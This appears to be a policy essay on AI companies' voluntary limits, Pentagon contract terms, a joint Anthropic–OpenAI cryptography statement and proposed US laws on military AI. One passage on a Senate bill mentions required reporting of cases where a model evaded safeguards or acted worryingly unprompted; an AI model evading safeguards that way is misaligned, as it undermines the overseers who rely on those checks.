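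Some promises became weaker within months. In February 2025, xAI's policy committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. By August, the new version said only that xAI "may" give qualified outsiders access to fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced several specific thresholds with vaguer ones in 2025. It also allowed itself, when deciding whether to deploy a model, to consider how much the model adds to the risk from competitors' models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic, unlike the other two companies, explained its reasons at length.

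Policies that measure risk against competitors, such as OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards, allow standards to fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found relative terms of some kind in the policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and they quote an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. The Seoul commitments do not prevent such a decline, because each company sets its own thresholds.

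On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Trump administration's one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord calls for internal controls, a dedicated safety team, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the companies' existing practices already matched it. xAI and Anthropic both signed, seven months after they had given the Pentagon opposite answers. The four practices do not include limits on government use, and nobody has yet measured compliance.

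### The cryptography statement of December 2026

In the months before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Their researchers made the discoveries independently, while testing models that neither company had released. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, and the newest encryption standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, do not share them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was valid and posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

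The companies told the US government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that this alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), that the administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Google had also reported progress, to a lesser extent. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the research. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 8 December 2026) reported that the NSA disputes having asked for a pause. The companies' answer is public, but the evidence for the request is reporting that the agency contests.

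That answer was a joint statement of 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. Most of it describes what the two companies had already done or were doing:

| Subject | What the companies announced | What they did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| The findings | They had restricted access to them | How many people would have access, or for how long the limits would last |
| Publication | They were not publishing their methods or exact discovery dates | Never to publish them |
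| Their models | They were adding safeguards, inside and outside the company, against help with new attacks on widely used cryptography | A standard the safeguards must meet, or an outside check |
| Security | They had tightened it around their most capable models | Any particular level of protection |
| Research | They test models' cryptographic abilities before release, to give defenders time | A pause or a limit on this work |
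| Their own systems | They would move to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027 | – |

The companies came close to rejecting a pause. They wrote that repeatedly trying to break a system is best practice in cryptography, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They also wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". This is how a firm reasons when it expects a rival to go ahead whether or not the firm itself pauses.

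By withholding the December findings, Anthropic gave up some credit with the researchers and investors it competes for. Those findings would have drawn far more attention than the two other cryptographic results it had detailed in July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one of which significantly weakened a proposed digital-signature scheme. Publishing the July results was less dangerous because they affected no system in use.

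Each firm has a direct interest in keeping this commitment because both depend on the cryptography in question until they finish replacing it, and a disaster traced to an AI model would hurt all developers. This is much closer to the shared danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model than to a dispute over a contract. The government also favored restraint. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House circulated the statement and that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the companies' conduct to the accord they had signed in September.

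A breach would still be hard to detect. Outsiders cannot see who has access to the findings or what the companies' researchers are working on. The NSA may see more, since VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows them. But the joint statement covers only two firms, and either could loosen its restrictions without the other finding out.

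### What the cases have in common

A commitment can last for years without affecting the buyer. Amazon extended its ban on police use while police departments kept using other companies' software to search faces. Google kept its weapons pledge for more than six years, during which Maven grew into a programme worth hundreds of millions of dollars. These limits let a company stay out of work it considered wrong for as long as they lasted, but they failed almost at once as a way to stop that work.

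Only the drug makers clearly changed what a government customer could do, and only in some states and for some years. Nearly every approved manufacturer refused to supply drugs for executions, European governments backed them with export controls, and the companies wrote the restriction into contracts with their distributors. The refusal constrained only states that could not find a willing pharmacy or were slow to adopt another method. This fits the supplier-count condition, but a government can sometimes raise the count by creating a new supplier.

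A joint refusal by AI suppliers might be more or less effective than the drug makers' refusal. It could leave the Pentagon with a larger gap in supply, because no small company can build a frontier model to order the way a pharmacy can mix an execution drug. But open-weight models, unlike execution drugs, keep improving, and one may become good enough for a disputed use without any company breaking its promise.

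The cases among competitors offer less guidance than they seem to, because no dominant buyer offered one firm a contract to leave or threatened another for staying. Large customers had reasons to want DNA screening, and governments asked for the White House and Seoul commitments. Even with that support, the White House and Seoul commitments produced patchy results, which is a bad sign for a limit that a customer is trying to break. DNA screening shows that firms can turn down a cheaper standard, though their large customers probably helped make the stricter one worth keeping.

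Whether a company keeps a promise seems to depend as much on what it gives up as on its conviction. Microsoft refused to sell to police departments that were not already its customers, and the AI companies agreed in September 2026 to practices that several of them already followed. Such promises last partly because they are easy to keep. Drug makers also had little reason to supply executions, which brought them very little revenue and a great deal of bad publicity. But an AI company whose rivals are building a large defence business gives up more each year by refusing that work.

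These seven cases were chosen because they are well known, and they differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered most. They also leave out whatever happened in private. There would be no public record if a supplier talked an agency out of a use before anyone signed a contract, or if it objected, lost the argument and delivered the product anyway.

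## Laws and contract rules that bind every supplier

A firm that voluntarily limits how its AI is used cannot stop the Pentagon from looking for a supplier without that limit. A law can make that search pointless by forbidding the Pentagon to use any company's AI in that way. A contract rule can do the opposite by requiring every supplier to accept all lawful uses. Firms then stop competing over limits because none of them may set limits stricter than the law.

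### How a general rule changes the payoffs

In the first two-firm example, each firm gets 4 if both refuse the buyer's terms and 2 if both accept. If only one accepts, it gets 6 and the other gets −2. If a law stopped the disputed use completely, a supplier's consent would be worth nothing to the buyer, and both firms would get 4 whatever they signed.

Laws rarely work that well, because officials can rely on exceptions or break the law in secret. Let *w* be the chance that the forbidden work goes ahead anyway, and suppose the payoffs change in proportion to it. A firm that accepts alone then gets 4 + 2*w*, a firm that refuses alone gets 4 − 6*w*, and two firms that both accept get 4 − 2*w* each. Accepting still gives a slightly higher payoff than refusing, however small *w* is, but a minor drawback can now reverse that. Suppose agreeing to work that may be illegal lowers a firm's payoff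 by 0.5 because of legal risk and trouble with its staff.

| Chance that the forbidden work goes ahead (*w*) | What the firms face |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% | Refusing is better, whatever the rival does |
| Between 12.5% and 25% | A stag hunt, in which each firm refuses if it expects its rival to refuse |
| Above 25% | A prisoner's dilemma, in which both accept |

Without the law, *w* is 100%, and the same cost of 0.5 makes no difference because a firm that accepts alone still gets 5.5. A law can therefore support a shared limit even if officials sometimes evade it, but a law with wide exceptions may have very little effect.

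Under a mandatory all-lawful-uses clause, each firm can decide only whether to sell to the Pentagon. Equal terms in theory make a joint refusal easier, but if the clause is in every contract, firms that refuse it together must give up the whole Pentagon market, including work that none of them objects to. The clause also strengthens Pentagon negotiators, who can tell a supplier that they have no authority to make an exception.

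### The Pentagon's clause and its limits

The rules that exist or that Congress has considered differ in who can change them.

| Rule | What it does | Status in early December 2026 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's instruction of 9 January 2026 | Puts "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services | Department policy | The defense secretary |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | Department policy | The department |
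| Section 1647 of the Senate committee's defence bill | Would forbid three uses of AI and put the weapons review into law | Approved in committee in June | Congress |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Would make large AI contractors report on security and model behaviour | Proposed in October | Congress |

Hegseth's rule is somewhat flexible, since OpenAI won extra wording on surveillance in March. But all eight suppliers in the May deals agreed to "lawful operational use", so the rule was still the starting point for each of them.

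If Congress banned a particular use of AI, every contract that permits all lawful uses would immediately stop permitting that one, without renegotiation. OpenAI has a particular reason to want a statute on weapons, because its contract's limit on autonomous weapons rests on existing rules, mainly a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, and the Pentagon could not rewrite a statute.

The case for the clause is weaker at civilian agencies, because an office processing benefit claims usually has time to consult a vendor, while a military commander may not. Agencies that tax or police Americans also hold much of the personal data that makes mass surveillance a worry. If every civilian agency adopted the Pentagon's clause, a supplier that wanted to keep a surveillance limit would have to give up all federal work.

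Procurement rules can also raise standards. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill, would require AI vendors to attach sources to their models' outputs as a condition of winning or keeping a contract. It would also bar the defence department from buying AI unless the contractor supplied a detailed list of the software, data and hardware behind it. A careful firm would not lose work by meeting these requirements, because its rivals would have to meet them too.

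### What the Senate committee proposed

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced a bill on military AI on 8 June. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) presented the bill as following the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist AI companies over their safeguards. The sponsors also wanted the military to adopt AI quickly. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) warned that the United States could lose a decisive military advantage if it fell behind China and Russia.

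The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted much of the text. The committee approved the whole defence bill in closed session on 10 June by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

Section 1647 begins by making it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable. It then forbids the defense secretary to use AI in three ways, unless another statute allows it:

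- to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon;
- to monitor people in the United States, or analyse information about them, in ways the Constitution does not permit;
- to apply lethal force with an autonomous weapon "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

The weapons and surveillance prohibitions cover the same subjects as Anthropic's two red lines, and they would apply whichever company supplied the model.

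The weapons prohibition would give the requirement for human judgment the force of law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting its own directive. An official would have to verify each system before development and again before use. Operators could report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal, and a central repository modelled on aviation safety reporting would collect reports of failures and near misses.

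The requirement is still vague. The bill divides "levels of human judgment" into two categories according to how dangerous a weapon would be if it failed, but from these a commander still would not know how much a person must decide. Senator Mark Kelly added the idea of "ultimate human responsibility" (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*), which the bill defines partly as the ability to supervise or stop the use of force "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that those words allow a weapon with no way to stop an attack once it has begun. However, another part of the section requires a means of deactivating systems that behave illegally or in unintended ways.

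The surveillance prohibition is much weaker. It bars what the Constitution already forbids and exempts activities that comply with "applicable provisions of law". If the Pentagon may lawfully buy a commercial dataset and search it today, that exemption probably covers searching it with AI too, even though the prohibition applies "regardless of the origin of the data used".

A later subsection may remove even that protection, because it applies the section's requirements only to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. Read literally, this exempts a model that searches Americans' location records and has no part in targeting. A court might decide that a prohibition is not a "requirement" and still applies, but the wording gives the Pentagon a strong argument that it does not.

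The committee loosened some provisions of the Coons–Reed bill as introduced (U.S. Senate, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, 2026) and tightened others.

| Subject | Coons–Reed bill | Committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring people in the United States | Refers to a warrant based on probable cause, with an exception for activities that follow other laws | Keeps the exception and drops the warrant |
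| Weapons that no human continuously monitors | Exempt if the secretary finds them safer than the alternatives and no defence committee objects within 30 days | No such exemption |
| Updated legal review before use | An under secretary may waive it during a conflict | No such waiver |
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons and AI generally, with listed exceptions | Lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting |

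The committee also wrote that nothing in the section should prevent the rapid deployment of AI in a crisis or war, and that the section is "temporary in nature" until the technology matures. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reported that Coons and Reed similarly wanted human oversight and a manual override until AI reached "a reliability threshold". Amodei has taken much the same position on autonomous weapons.

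Other sections would affect bargaining power between the Pentagon and its suppliers without mentioning usage limits. One would require the department to put more models, and a wider variety, on GenAI.mil, which would make each supplier easier to replace. Another would extend a ban on certain Chinese AI to models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others, and to anything derived from them. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, which the Pentagon could otherwise run without any supplier's consent. Removing these substitutes would give American suppliers slightly more leverage.

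### The October bill and the final defence bill

In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill to tighten oversight of companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. A covered firm would have to report who can reach its model weights, any sabotage or theft, and any case in which a model evaded safeguards or took worrying actions unprompted. It would have 72 hours to report a national-security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw in a model. It would also have to certify every 90 days that its information was still accurate.

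Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". The reporting rules would help the department notice an unreliable or compromised model, but they would not limit how the department uses a reliable one. Because suppliers would report only to the department, a company could not use the reports to learn whether a rival had weakened its limits. The department would learn a great deal about each supplier's weaknesses, which might help it justify a future supply-chain-risk designation.

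The department may have spent far less than its agreements' ceilings, so some important suppliers might not have to report if the final rules apply the $100 million threshold to money spent.

On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favour of taking up the committee's defence bill, but the motion failed because it needed 60 votes, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. The House Armed Services Committee had included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and an update of the policy on autonomous systems. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, but found the House friendlier to industry.

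Supporters of firmer limits were still campaigning in late October, when the Center for American Progress urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to put "robust guardrails" in the bill. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had combined from its own bill and the House version, but it did not list which AI provisions they had kept.

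The compromise bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a research title with sections on the autonomy of unmanned ships, a plan for drone units and a trial of tools for securing AI data. Those sections do not show what became of the three prohibitions in section 1647, so suppliers should treat the prohibitions as a proposal unless they appear in the signed act. Congress chose not to constrain the administration on a far larger question, since the compromise sets no limits on the war with Iran, as The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported.

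### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and it gets stronger as the number of suppliers grows. If eight companies each defined mass surveillance differently, an analyst who switched models might find the same search allowed on one and blocked on the next. Voters would have no say in any of the definitions. Even people who like Anthropic's limits might object if a chief executive with other convictions refused to let a model help defend an ally.

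The best reply is that "elected government" includes institutions that can disagree with each other. Hegseth imposed the lawful-use rule without a vote in Congress. Five months later, a committee of elected senators wanted to write limits on two of the disputed subjects into law. If a company holds out for a limit before Congress has decided, its position may be closer to the eventual law than the department's. Calling one company's refusal a veto also exaggerates its power, though a joint refusal would be closer to a veto.

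Opponents of the Pentagon's rule argue that law lags behind what AI can do, and the timetable supports them. The committee voted about three and a half months after Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei, and the negotiated text appeared six months after the vote. By then the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to suppliers that had accepted its terms.

Defenders of the rule can reply that slow legislation does not entitle a company to set the rules itself. Amodei could take his worries about commercial data to Congress, and the June proposals show that senators were willing to act. That is a good reason for companies to seek legislation, but a weak justification for making them supply their models for the disputed use in the meantime. The Pentagon benefits from delay because the mandatory clause gives it the terms it wants until the law changes.

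Another strong argument is that American businesses can generally choose what they sell, just as the Pentagon can choose its vendors. But a seller's freedom to refuse has limits in an emergency. The Defense Production Act lets the government put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, and a country at war could not sensibly let its only capable supplier walk away. It is less clear that the act would let the government demand a version of a product that the company does not sell. Congress could give the military that power over AI models by statute, with conditions and compensation. The government can get a similar result without a debate in Congress by threatening a company's other business.

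The argument about secrecy has a precedent. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk under orders from a secret court. The public learned of the programme only through a leak in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York, hearing the case in the open, held that the statute the government relied on had never authorised the programme. Until then, an all-lawful-uses clause would have allowed a supplier's model to search those records, because officials treated the programme as lawful.

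Government lawyers could answer that inspectors general, congressional committees and judges can all examine classified work, while a supplier such as Anthropic often sees less of it than any of them. That is a serious weakness in relying on a company to protect the public. But the phone-records programme lasted for years even though judges and congressional committees were watching it. A contractual limit at least gives one more party a reason to ask questions and the standing to complain.

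On balance, elected lawmakers should set the permanent limits, since they can bind every supplier and are accountable to voters for the result. Until they do, the democratic argument justifies replacing a company that refuses, but not punishing it in non-military markets.

### Rivals asking the state to slow them down

AI companies have also asked for rules on themselves. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier development, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general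 pause.

The four men lead competing companies, and each has reason to fear that the others would get ahead if his company slowed down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms in the middle region need assurance before they slow down. A law could provide it, because the state can inspect every firm and punish any that breaks the rules. The companies could also ask for such a law with little antitrust risk.

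Musk expressed support even though xAI was the first of the four original suppliers to accept the Pentagon's terms. A company can welcome a rule that binds everyone even if it is unwilling to restrain itself alone. But companies risk little by publicly supporting a law that may never pass. Their support would be more convincing if they kept backing a bill after seeing what they would lose under it.

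David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. In regulatory capture, an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of customers or new competitors. The charge has some force, because large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups and can offer officials expertise that few others have. A compulsory wait may also protect the leader. If one firm is three months ahead and both must wait 90 days after each major advance, the leader stays three months ahead.

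But the wait also sets the leader back three months, and a rule that applied only to the most powerful models would spare most small companies. Whether the charge was fair would depend on the rule's design. Sacks' description would fit a licensing system run mainly on the advice of the largest companies, but a rule that exempted small developers and let outsiders challenge official decisions would be hard to explain as protection for incumbents.

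An American law would not bind foreign developers. It would provide less assurance if they were close behind, and the companies it covered would have a reason to ask for exceptions whenever a foreign rival advanced.

### When the enforcer is also a customer

Unlike a law on pacing, which would restrain the companies, a law on military use would restrain the government that has to carry it out. An administration has little reason to police itself strictly. Under the committee's proposal, the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else the defense secretary chose, would verify autonomous weapons. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is the under secretary. The defense secretary would also write the annual report to Congress.

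Independent testing would help, and the proposal gives a large role to the Pentagon's office for operational testing. But the Arms Control Association says the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With fewer testers and more systems to examine, the office would have to delay deployments or test each system less thoroughly. In the two-firm example, weaker enforcement raises *w*, and the firms may again accept terms that the law was supposed to make worthless.

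Pacing laws create a different danger, because a government that can block training could favor suppliers that accept its contract terms, even without saying so. Amodei is therefore asking for powers that a hostile administration could use against Anthropic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delayed model would cost a company $1 billion and that refusing a Pentagon clause raises the chance of delay from 5% to 15%. Refusing would then add $100 million in expected costs, equal to one year's share of the original Pentagon agreement's ceiling.

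His position is still consistent if the law limits official discretion. Anthropic sued over sanctions that it considered punishment for its views, and it can still support a published safety test that applies equally to its rivals without contradicting itself. Congress could give the decision to an agency that does not buy frontier models for the military, forbid that agency to consider a company's contract terms, and require written reasons that a court could review quickly. It could also let the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, examine classified uses and report whether the Pentagon had obeyed the limits, so that suppliers would not have to rely on the Pentagon or a competitor to learn of a breach.
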